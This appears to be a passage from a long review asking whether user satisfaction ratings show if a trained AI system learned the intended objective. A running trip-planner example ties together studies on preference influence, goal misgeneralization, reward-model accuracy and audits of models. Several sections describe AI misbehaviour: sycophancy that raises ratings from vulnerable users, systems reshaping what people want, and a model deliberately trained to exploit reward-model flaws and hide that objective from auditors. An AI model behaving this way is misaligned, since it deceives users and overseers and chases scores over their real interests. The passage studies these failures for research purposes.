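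An average score would do little to reveal such a problem. If 2 percent of users raised their ratings from 3 to 7 because the assistant encouraged them, the average would rise by 0.08 points, and a developer would see a slight improvement.

Williams and colleagues did not test real users, partly because doing so could have harmed them, and they describe some of their simulated feedback as unrealistic. The GPT-4o update, released about six months later, showed that a product trained partly on user feedback could become more sycophantic, but not that a model had singled out vulnerable people. Chandna and colleagues, who criticized the experiment on stories and programs, accept that training on user feedback has caused problems in real products, but they describe such feedback as importantly different from the paid annotators' judgments used in standard RLHF. Micah Carroll, one of these critics,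 also co-led the study with simulated users.

### When the system changes what people want

So far, the intended objective has stayed the same while the system found easier ways to raise its score. A system could also change what people want, so that they become easier to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who does not want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories. The first time it does, he would rate the result −100. But seeing the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he would then rate each further item +100. If the system shows him ten items, the total depends on which of his preferences count:

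Bob's preferences at the time of each item: −100 + 9 × 100 = 800

Bob's original preferences: 10 × (−100) = −1,000.

A system trained to raise the sum of Bob's ratings would accept a bad first rating to get the nine good ones after it. Those nine ratings would be sincere, and he would not regret them later, so even an honest and well-informed report of his current preferences would not reveal the problem. Similarly, if the trip planner gradually persuaded the traveller to prefer package tours because they are easier for it to arrange, her high scores would accurately reflect her new preferences.

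Carroll and colleagues point out that holding the system to a person's original preferences instead can prevent that person from changing for the better. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he was about to lose interest in them. A therapy chatbot might similarly support unhealthy ways of thinking that its user would otherwise have come to question.

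The researchers compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each could either reward influence that people would not want or make a system so cautious that it would often do nothing. They also note that welcome influence can produce the same ratings. For example, Bob might expect to hate museums, visit one because the system suggested it and want to see many more. His ratings would follow the same pattern as with the conspiracy theories, so a developer would have to find out how his preferences changed and whether he would have agreed to it beforehand.

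## Do satisfied users get what they need?

Researchers can test satisfaction scores without working out what produced them. They compare what people say about a system with measurements of what happened to those people. For the traveller, this would mean comparing her score of 6 with what she paid, whether she made her connection and how tired she was when she reached her sister. Researchers have made similar comparisons for quiz questions, programming, personal advice, medical care and university teaching.

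### Preferred plans and helpful plans

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) studied step-by-step plans, which are more like an itinerary than most chatbot replies are. They had language models write two plans for answering each of 300 questions, which were either mathematical word problems or trivia that required several facts. The plans did not give away the answer. For the question "Where was the first tsar born?", the first step might be to find out who the first tsar was.

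The researchers recruited 126 people. Participants saw both plans for a question and chose the one they expected to help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called it a tie. A website then gave them one of the two plans at random, regardless of their choice, and showed it one step at a time. They had three minutes and could use a calculator for the mathematics questions and a web search for the trivia questions. Participants made 5,584 comparisons and followed a plan 4,388 times.

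Skilled people can succeed with a poor plan, so the researchers needed more than average success rates to tell which plan had helped more. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a skill θ for each person and a difficulty β for each question when answered with a particular plan. In its standard form, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(θ − β))),

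where γ is how sharply the question separates skilled people from unskilled ones. The formula has the same shape as Bradley-Terry, except that a person competes with a question instead of one trip with another. If γ is 1, someone whose skill is one point above the difficulty answers correctly 73 percent of the time, and someone one point below it 27 percent. A related equation covered the time people took when they were right. Of the two plans for a question, the one with the lower difficulty counted as more helpful.

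The plan most people preferred was also the more helpful one for 52 percent of the mathematics questions and 56 percent of the trivia questions. Choosing at random would give 50 percent. Six reward models and GPT-4o, which developers often use in place of human judges, did little better, at 51 to 60 percent.

These figures may understate how well people could tell which plan was more helpful. Each plan had only about seven attempts, so luck, which no judge could have predicted, must sometimes have decided which of two similar plans counted as more helpful. Balepur and colleagues also made a comparison that avoids this problem. The website assigned plans at random, so people sometimes followed the plan they had preferred and sometimes the one they had rejected. They were about as fast and accurate either way. This result also rules out the possibility that people know what suits them personally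 even if the majority is wrong about what helps most people.

People tended to prefer shorter plans. They also liked trivia plans that repeated words from the question and mathematics plans with repetitive wording, which may have looked orderly. These surface features accounted for 12 to 14 percent of the variation in preferences, but only about 5 percent of the variation in helpfulness for trivia, where shorter plans did help, and none for mathematics.

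In one question, people had to work out how many three-point shots a basketball player averaged per game, given her total points over 15 games and the other shots she made in each. Most preferred a plan that used the totals for all 15 games to one that started with her points per game. Only 30 percent of those who followed the totals plan got the answer right the first time, compared with everyone who followed the other plan. The totals plan was correct, too. In a sample of failed attempts with unhelpful plans, most failures came from correct steps that people carried out badly. An expert could therefore confirm that a plan is correct without knowing whether people can carry it out.

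People stated these preferences before following either plan, so the study measured their predictions. The traveller's 6 is also a prediction.

### Mistakes that users don't notice

Trying a system first doesn't help much if its mistakes are hard to see. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge from photographs whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food. A simulated AI recommended an answer each time and was wrong in a quarter of cases. It explained half its recommendations with a list of the ingredients it had supposedly recognized, and the other half with four photographs of plates it had supposedly classed as similar. The table gives the results for the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation.

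| | Ingredient list | Similar photographs |
|---|---|---|
| People who preferred this AI | 63% | 37% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

Most people preferred the explanations that left them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Preferences also depended on the task. In a separate experiment, people predicted the AI's answer instead of giving their own, and 62 percent preferred the photographs.

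However, people who saw explanations rated the AI as more helpful than people who received only recommendations did (3.8 versus 3.3 out of 5), and they also answered more questions correctly (74 versus 68 percent). A developer relying on ratings would have been right to offer explanations, but might have chosen the wrong kind.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gap between ratings and results. In the study, 24 students each received two programs that trained machine-learning models, with four planted errors in each program. They had 10 to 15 minutes with a chatbot to improve each model's performance. For one program, the chatbot agreed with their mistaken ideas about what was wrong, and for the other, a different chatbot corrected them. On average, students achieved 49 percent of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5 percent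 with the agreeable one, and the 5 percent improvement could be due to chance.

Even so, the students did not rate the two chatbots significantly differently on helpfulness or reliability. When interviewers asked about differences, only seven students mentioned anything related to agreement. Some blamed themselves, including one who thought the session with the agreeable chatbot had gone badly because their own questions were uninformed.

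A study of 24 people is too small to show that the ratings were really equal. But the students gave significantly higher ratings for how much they had improved the model when they had used the correcting chatbot. They could check this because the program displayed the model's accuracy and other measures of performance. They seem to have had some idea of how well they had done without realizing that the chatbot was part of the reason. Asking about the result was therefore more informative than asking about the chatbot, although developers more often want to know about the chatbot.

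### Faster in their own estimation

Someone can see a result clearly and still misjudge how much a tool contributed, because the contribution depends on what would have happened without the tool. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measured this kind of mistake in a randomized trial (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each task.

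The programmers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24 percent, and after the trial they estimated that it had shortened them by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI. If a task would take 100 minutes without AI, they thought it had taken 80 minutes with AI when it had taken 119. The true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 39 percent, but even a 2 percent slowdown is far from the 20 percent reduction they estimated.

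The programmers knew how long each task took because they had reported their own working time. They went wrong in comparing those times with how long the same tasks would have taken without AI, which nobody could observe. The traveller would face the same difficulty if a form asked how much time the trip planner had saved her.

The trial doesn't show how current tools affect programmers' speed. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025. Ten programmers from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 percent less, though either difference could be due to chance. The real savings were probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks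 for the same reason.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that compared two of Anthropic's models. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, matched in about 4.4 hours what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6. AI therefore probably does save the programmers time now, but they already believed this when it did not.

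Answers to such questions also depend on the wording. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, they gave median answers of only 1.4 to 2 times. AI may lead people to do extra tasks that are quick but not very important. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

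### Weeks of advice and companionship

A user may need weeks to find out whether personal advice was any good. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) therefore waited two to three weeks before asking people how the advice had turned out. They had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. At the follow-up, about 76 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Their well-being was no better than the control group's, and it had been slightly worse immediately after the conversation.

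The follow-up also included a satisfaction question, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who said they had followed the advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not. The difference was just as large in the control group, where any advice was mostly about hobbies, and the two groups' ratings were about the same overall. People who are ready to make changes may both follow advice and feel better for other reasons, so a developer without a control group might wrongly conclude that the advice had worked.

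With a control group, the ratings agreed with the measures of well-being, since neither showed any benefit from discussing a problem instead of a hobby. This agreement is limited evidence, because the researchers also measured well-being with questionnaires, which would miss some of the same benefits, such as a better job that starts in three months.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied repeated use. In the study, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the numbers the model computes internally as it writes to make some versions seek a relationship with the user, for example by joking, expressing emotions and talking about themselves. Other versions were cold and formal. The table shows how much higher people rated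 the relationship-seeking versions on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Advantage of relationship-seeking versions |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Understood me and felt connected | +10.3 |
| Helpful | +0.2 |

After the four weeks, the researchers found no difference in emotional health, such as depression and anxiety, or in social health, such as loneliness. Of the four ratings, only helpfulness matched this result. Helpfulness ratings also differed by conversation topic in the same direction as emotional health. People who discussed personal matters rated the chatbot as less helpful than people who discussed politics did, and they ended the month with slightly worse emotional health.

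The other ratings would have misled a developer, especially one who collected them early. Users rated relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging in the first conversation but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Users of these versions also became sadder about ending the conversations and more interested in having an AI companion in future. Across all versions, 23 percent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They might have kept using it despite enjoying it less and getting no measurable health benefit, so continued use can also mislead developers.

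The experiment also tested whether people respond to what a system knows about them. Participants whose chatbot had access to their earlier conversations rated its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for chatbots without access, but they did not find it more engaging, likeable or helpful. Among people whose chatbot had no access, the relationship-seeking versions were still rated 13 points more personalized than the formal ones, so a friendly manner made people believe the chatbot knew more about them than it did.

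*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a shorter experiment at Google DeepMind, in which 992 people talked to a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. Depending on the group, the model had summaries of their earlier conversations, a profile based on a long survey, or no information about them. Repeated use changed how competent and useful people found the model more than personalization did. A developer therefore could not treat a trend in these ratings as a sign that the system was learning. The same was true of Ibrahim and colleagues' assistant, which could not remember anyone.

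### Patients and students

Hospitals and universities have used satisfaction ratings for decades, and researchers still disagree about how useful they are. In 2012, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published an analysis of about 52,000 American adults who had rated their doctors and health care. Compared with the least satisfied quarter, the most satisfied quarter later spent about 9 percent more on health care, was more likely to be admitted to hospital, and had a 26 percent higher death rate.

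One possible reason is that doctors please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and drugs. Another is that seriously ill people see their doctors more often and come to appreciate them. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for differences in health, but people who are about to become very ill may differ in ways that a survey doesn't record.

Other research is more favorable to ratings. Cathal Doyle, Laura Lennox and Derek Bell reviewed 55 studies in 2013 and found that patients who reported better experiences usually also received safer and more effective care. This does not prove that patients are good judges of medicine, because a good experience could itself improve the outcome. For example, a patient who likes her doctor may be more willing to take the prescribed drugs.

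The two sides may also be talking about different questions. Patients know whether a nurse explained how to take a new drug, but usually not whether it was the right drug. In a 2006 study of 236 older patients, Chang and colleagues measured communication and technical quality separately. Patients who reported better communication gave higher overall ratings, but those who received technically better care did not. If the same is true of trip planners, an overall rating would mostly reflect how well the planner explained its proposals.

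Researchers can test student ratings more strictly because many universities divide a large course into sections with different teachers but the same exam. In 1981, Peter Cohen combined studies of such courses and found a correlation of 0.43 between ratings of teachers and their students' results. Bob Uttl, Carmela White and Daniela Wong Gonzalez re-examined this evidence in 2017 and found that the high correlations came mainly from small studies, which are more vulnerable to chance and may be less likely to be published when they find no relationship. The larger studies showed little or no relationship.

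Defenders of student ratings reasonably reply that a valid rating might not match exam results. The psychologist Herbert Marsh had long argued that good teaching has several dimensions and that no single measure, such as an exam, can capture them all. A teacher may inspire students to continue with a subject without raising their marks that term. Teachers of the same course may also differ too little for a correlation to show up. But these arguments are not evidence that the ratings measure the other dimensions accurately.

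Scott Carrell and James West followed students from introductory to advanced courses at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to teachers at random. They reported in 2010 that teachers whose students did well in an introductory course tended to get better ratings, but that students of highly rated teachers tended to do worse in the more advanced courses. Perhaps the popular teachers concentrated on the coming exam, while others gave students a deeper understanding that helped them later. Students could judge how the current course was going when they rated a teacher, but not how well it had prepared them for the next one.

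### When ratings follow outcomes

Ratings are most reliable when people see the result before rating and can check it against what they needed. Students in Bo and colleagues' study could watch their model's performance change, and their ratings of the improvement followed that change. In usability tests, satisfaction was also most closely linked to success when users gave a rating right after a task with a definite end. Shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study gave more accurate ratings once they knew whether the television had the resolution they needed.

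Users can see a tool's result without knowing how much the tool contributed to it. The programmers in METR's study could see that their code worked, but not whether AI had made them faster. To measure a tool's contribution, evaluators need a comparison with people or tasks that did without it. The same is true of advice, medicine and teaching, where people often improve, recover or learn without help. In these fields, the most important results may also come long after users fill in the satisfaction form.

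On her way home, the traveller can judge whether the second change bothered her and whether the fare matched the one the planner showed. She can't judge whether she would have preferred the direct train, because she never saw that option.

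## Can an unbiased score tell the right objective from a wrong one that behaves the same?

Even an unbiased score could fail to show what the planner has learned, because planners with different objectives can propose the same trips. Suppose the traveller isn't swayed by politeness, warmth or flattery, waits until she is home to rate the trip, and has seen all the alternatives. Her score then depends only on how well the trip suited her, so she would give the same trip the same score whichever planner proposed it.

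Suppose the direct train was also the fastest on every journey she has rated so far. One planner has learned to minimize changes and another to minimize travel time. Both would have proposed the direct train each time and earned the same scores, so nobody could tell the two planners apart from even a thousand such scores.

Then she plans a journey on a different line, where the direct train takes 5 hours and a trip with one change takes 3.5 hours for the same price. Her real weights are −0.6 points per hour and −0.5 per change, so the direct trip is worth −3.0 to her and the faster one −2.6. The planner that minimizes changes proposes the direct trip, which is worse for her, and nothing in its record indicated that it would.

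The other planner is wrong too, although it chose well here. If a direct trip took 3.5 hours and a trip with one change took 3, the direct trip would suit her better (−2.1 compared with −2.3), but this planner would propose the faster one.

More precise ratings would not help. Suppose that on all the trips she rated, each change added exactly one hour. An extra change then cost her 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 points, and any two weights that add up to 1.1 fit her ratings perfectly:

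| What the planner has learned | Loss per hour | Loss per change | Value of the 5-hour direct trip | Value of the 3.5-hour trip with one change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her real weights | 0.6 | 0.5 | −3.0 | −2.6 |
| Only time matters | 1.1 | 0 | −5.5 | −3.85 |
| Only changes matter | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | −1.1 |

Such an error does little harm as long as her journeys stay the same. If the planner makes it on one journey in 50 and loses her 0.4 points each time, the average loss is 0.008 points per journey. But if the railway slows its direct trains, the planner could make the same error on most of her journeys.

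### Which differences matter

Researchers usually write an objective as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each step a system takes. A *policy* is the system's rule for choosing steps, and it is optimal if it collects the most total reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from observed behavior. Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme case of a reward function that is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal for it, so it fits any behavior.

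Some of these differences never matter. Doubling all the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does a less obvious change called *potential shaping*:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here R₁ is the original reward for taking action a in situation s and ending in situation s′. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and Φ assigns a number to each situation. The formula adds a bonus for reaching a situation and subtracts it on leaving.

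For example, suppose the traveller can go to Lyon through Dijon, with a reward of −3 for the first leg and −2 for the second. If γ is 1 and Φ is 5 for Dijon and 0 elsewhere, the rewards become 2 and −7. The total is still −5, so a direct train worth −4 is still better. If the planner got the 5 points for reaching Dijon and never lost them, it would send everyone through Dijon. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that shaping and positive scaling are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment.

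In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which differences between reward functions cannot be settled by various kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts. They call an ambiguity harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in that use. By this test, confusing travel time with the number of changes was harmless on the traveller's old routes but not on the new line.

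Skalse and colleagues also proved that a change in the environment can make a harmless ambiguity serious. Suppose that a tight connection fails 10 percent of the time and that missing it loses the traveller 10 points, for an average loss of 1 point. A planner that has learned to subtract 1 point for every tight connection, missed or not, will make the same choices as one that subtracts 10 points for each missed connection. If engineering works then raise the failure rate to 50 percent, the average loss rises to 5 points, but the first planner still subtracts 1. They showed that, in the worst case the data permit, the learned reward can take practically any value wherever the consequences of an action have changed, though a particular system may do much better.

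The right comparisons can remove most of the ambiguity. If the traveller rated journeys after taking them, her ratings of missed and successful connections would differ by 10 points, and the second planner's mistake would be obvious. Skalse and colleagues found that, in theory, unlimited comparisons between all possible pieces of behavior determine the reward function for everything that can actually happen. This assumes that people make errors exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The errors help because their frequency shows how much better one trip is than another. If someone picks the better trip 69 percent of the time, the difference is about 0.8 points, but if she always picks it, her choices show only which trip is better.

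Observing the same person in different environments also helps. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate superficial ambiguities, such as scale, from those that a new environment could resolve. They give a method for a learner that can choose any environments, and the number it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible situations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that sufficiently different environments can identify the person's objective under one common model of behavior. The planner's makers would therefore learn more from a few journeys on lines with slow direct trains than from thousands more on the old routes. But they would have to suspect that time and changes were the problem, or vary the journeys widely enough to include such cases by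 chance.

### The agent that ignored the coin

Real systems have learned wrong objectives from correct rewards. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training.

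The agents learned to play well, but when the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. They could still avoid obstacles but were pursuing something other than the coin. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. It differs from Goodhart's law, where training raises the score on a flawed measure. Here the reward was correct, but going right had always earned it during training.

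Langosco and colleagues then tested whether the agent had learned to run to the right or to the wall at the end. They made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got that far. But the part of the agent that predicts future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. Two parts of the same system had learned different substitutes for the coin, so the system may not have a single learned objective.

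In another experiment, agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Training had given them no basis for choosing between color and shape, so whether choosing the gem was a mistake depends on what the designers had wanted.

Variety in training can help, but a developer can't assume that a little will be enough. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the CoinRun levels made the agents much more likely to go for it. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But an agent trained to find cheese in the corner of a maze kept heading for the corner until the researchers had spread the cheese over quite a large area.

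Later work examined which wrong goals agents learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find colored shapes in mazes, some with one goal and others with two in succession. They then gave each agent 276 pairs of objects to choose between. For 90 percent of the pairs not used to calculate the scores, the Bradley-Terry formula, with one score per object, correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

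In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than color, whereas color had mattered more in the choice between the gem and the line. Goals from the first round of training often persisted after the second, and reversing the order of the rounds could significantly change what an agent preferred. If a trip planner behaved like this, its current ratings might not reveal a preference left over from earlier training. Brown and Young could predict many preferences from the agents' training history, which suggests that developers should examine that history as well as the scores.

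These agents were small and played simple games, but Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) produced a similar failure in a language model in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They first trained the model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labeled A. Accuracy on these rose from 40 to 63 percent, but accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 40 percent to zero, because the model now almost always answered as Alice. An evaluator who saw only the questions labeled A would have reported an improvement. The researchers built the model to fail this way, so the experiment shows that such failures are possible but doesn't show that they are common.

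*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that if two substantially different goals fit the training equally well, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in new situations.

### Wishes mixed with beliefs

The traveller's sincere ratings reflect what she believes as well as what she wants. Suppose she doesn't mind changing trains but thinks she will miss one connection in four, and missing one would lower a trip's value to her by 2 points. Each change then lowers the trip's expected value by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 points, just as if she disliked changing.

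In fact, connections on her line fail only one time in 20, so a change should lower a trip's value by 0.1 points. When she has to choose between a 4-hour direct trip and a 3.5-hour trip with one change, she picks the direct one (−2.4 versus −2.6). With the right information, she would value the other trip at −2.2 and choose it. A planner that has learned from her to avoid changes will keep booking direct trains, and she will keep approving, because she never takes the connection and so never finds out how reliable it is.

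*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) tested whether beliefs influence feedback when the goal stays the same. In its online games, 211 people, mostly students, helped an elf plan a route to a cookie without falling into holes. Some read that the ground was stable, and others that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. Participants gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging parts of a route to correct it, or placing obstacles to make the elf plan again. They never saw the elf walk, so they could not find out what the ground was really like.

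People who thought the edges were dangerous favored more cautious routes in all three games. A system that did not account for their beliefs could infer that they liked detours. Replacing ratings with corrections would not solve the problem, since beliefs influenced both.

Beliefs about slipping explained only part of the effect in the researchers' analysis. The instructions also had a direct effect, perhaps because some people took a warning about the ground as a hint about which route to choose. The researchers had tried to prevent this by describing the ground without recommending a route.

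People's beliefs about a system also affect how they judge its behavior. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, participants compared pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car, one showing a faster drive and the other a more cautious one, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Those who had seen the crashes preferred caution more often than those who had seen good driving.

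The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The researchers recruited 259 people but analyzed only 46 per group, mainly because many failed attention and confidence checks. They also used only answers that participants were extremely confident about. The finding is still a problem for reward learning, because "drive slowly" may mean "I like slow driving" or "I don't trust this car to drive fast". If the car improves, only someone who likes slow driving would still want it to drive slowly.

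Removing such beliefs from the feedback may not always be wise. In a simulation from the same paper, an agent had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff, and some of its moves were random. Training usually went better when the simulated raters had accurate beliefs about the agent. When half or nearly a third of its moves were random, it did best with raters who knew how unreliable it was. When 10 percent were random, however, it did better with raters who assumed it would make no errors.

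The wording of a question can change people's answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare short pieces of a driving game. One vehicle might have collected more points so far while another had made better decisions for the rest of the game. A system built on the assumption that people judge by points will misinterpret the choices of someone who judges by decisions. The researchers changed which standard people used by training them or showing them the relevant totals and, in some settings, by rewording the question. None of this changed the points that the game awarded, and people trained in one game did not reliably apply the same standard in another.

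### Measuring the objective directly

If scores can't separate two objectives, researchers can try to measure the learned objective itself. One measure is *regret*, how much worse the system's choice is than the best available one, judged by the intended objective. The planner that minimizes changes had zero regret on the old routes, but on the new line its regret is −2.6 − (−3.0) = 0.4.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, reviewed the measures researchers use when robots learn from people. Most of these measures are either something like regret or a comparison of the learned weights with the true ones. Wilde and Alonso-Mora illustrate the weakness of both kinds with a robot that has to balance the length of a path against how jerky it is. The user cares equally about the two, so the true weights are both 0.5.

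| Learned weights (length, jerkiness) | Similarity to true weights | Regret on the first task | Regret on the second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

A similarity of 1 would mean the two sets of weights were in the same proportion. Both estimates are equally good by this measure, but the first has lower regret on one task and the second has lower regret on the other. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that even nearly perfect similarity does not limit the loss in the worst case, and that good results on one task guarantee nothing about results on another.

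They also tested many random weights on three simulated robot tasks. The correlation between similarity and the robot's reward averaged only 0.41 to 0.45. The correlation between rewards in one setting and another was 0.44 and 0.48 for the two driving tasks but 0.80 for a robot arm that served drinks, so results sometimes carry over well. Learned weights might also behave differently from random ones.

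Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a measure called EPIC that ignores the harmless differences. It first converts each reward function to a standard form, which removes any potential shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two functions' rewards over a chosen set of steps and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 for reward functions that agree perfectly and 1 for exact opposites. *STARC* (2023), a later paper on such measures, explains that functions that differ only in shaping and positive scale have a distance of 0. Gleave and colleagues proved that the distance puts a limit on regret. In their experiments, the distance also predicted how well a system trained on the learned reward function would do, even in unseen environments.

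The result still depends on which cases the evaluator includes. Suppose three of the traveller's old trips took 3, 4 and 5 hours, with 0, 1 and 2 changes. Time and changes are perfectly correlated across these trips, so the distance between "shortest time" and "fewest changes" is 0, and the evaluator would see no difference between them. Adding the 5-hour direct trip and the 3.5-hour trip with one change lowers the correlation to 0.37 and raises the distance to 0.56.

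All these measures require knowing the intended objective, so researchers mostly use simulated users or assign the weights themselves. With real people, they can use held-out choices instead, though the result depends on which choices they hold out. EPIC also needs a learned reward function that the evaluator can examine. The planner has one, but a trained chatbot may have no separate part that represents its objective.

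### Accurate reward models and poor results

Developers commonly test how often a chatbot's reward model prefers the same reply as a person. This accuracy predicts the chatbot's later behavior less well than it appears to. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) used one reward model in place of human preferences, so that they knew the true objective. They then trained ten imitations of it on data with different shares of the preferences reversed, and used each imitation to improve a language model's replies.

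More accurate imitations tended to lead to less regret, but the relationship was weak, and imitations with similar accuracy could lead to very different regret. One reason is that accuracy counts all errors equally, even though some affect training more than others. Suppose a reward model ranks 95 of 100 pairs correctly but gives enormous scores to the flattering replies in the other five. Training will push the chatbot towards flattery, and those five errors may matter more than the 95 correct rankings. Accuracy predicted regret better when the test included more replies to each prompt, and worse when the test prompts differed from those the chatbot would later face.

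Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, studied reward models that learn individual users' tastes. Retraining a chatbot for every user would be too expensive, so the reward model guides the chatbot's choice of words as it writes. They compared several methods by how accurate the reward model was on its own and by whether the guided chatbot gave higher scores to the replies users preferred.

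The two rankings agreed only slightly. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.08 and 0.31. If there are no ties, the method with the more accurate reward model would also produce the better guided system in only 54 to 66 percent of pairs of methods. One method, LoRE, did well on both measures in a test of writing style, with 83 percent accuracy for the reward model and 81 percent for the guided system. An accurate reward model can therefore guide a system well, but its accuracy alone doesn't show that it will.

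In another test, Rezk and colleagues had the systems write titles for research papers and compared each one with the title the researcher had chosen. Reward models whose accuracy differed by 20 percentage points led to titles of almost the same quality. For larger language models, showing the model examples of that researcher's preferences worked better than using any of the reward models. Matching an author's own title is an imperfect standard too, since people may like a title they would never have written.

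### Searching for a planted objective

Auditors can also investigate a finished model without relying on ratings. To test whether such audits work, Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately gave a language model a bad objective in 2025. They trained it on documents about invented flaws in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also began to exploit flaws that had appeared only in the documents. It had learned to produce whatever its training suggested reward models would score highly. This is an extreme case of pursuing the score instead of what the score was meant to measure.

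Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective by searching the training data, examining the model's internal features and testing its behavior. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find the objective. Users who rate a chatbot also only talk to it, and they aren't trying to find its objective.

Researchers have since built more models with hidden behaviors, including *AuditBench* (2026), a collection for comparing auditing techniques. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) first checked whether 13 AuditBench models showed their planted behavior in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven did. The paper's own technique, which retrains a small part of a model, worked on all seven, but these were the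 models whose behavior was easiest to confirm. If an audit of one of the other six finds nothing, the auditors may have missed the behavior, or it may have barely been present.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a way to trace an objective inside a model. The researchers planted three objectives in each of two models, including one to promote an imaginary dessert called Lunaria Mousse. They found internal features that were 5 to 22 times as active when a model pursued a planted objective as when it gave ordinary answers. Suppressing these features stopped the behavior completely. This is stronger evidence than a conversation, because the researchers changed something inside the model and saw the result. But they already knew which prompts would trigger the behavior, and an advertisement for a dessert is easy to recognize.

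The trip planner's error would be harder to find because it looks reasonable. An auditor could read its weights and see that it subtracts 1.1 points for every change and nothing for time. Many travellers want the fewest changes, so the auditor could not call this a mistake without knowing what this traveller wants.

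## What study would separate a learned objective from a pleasant interaction?

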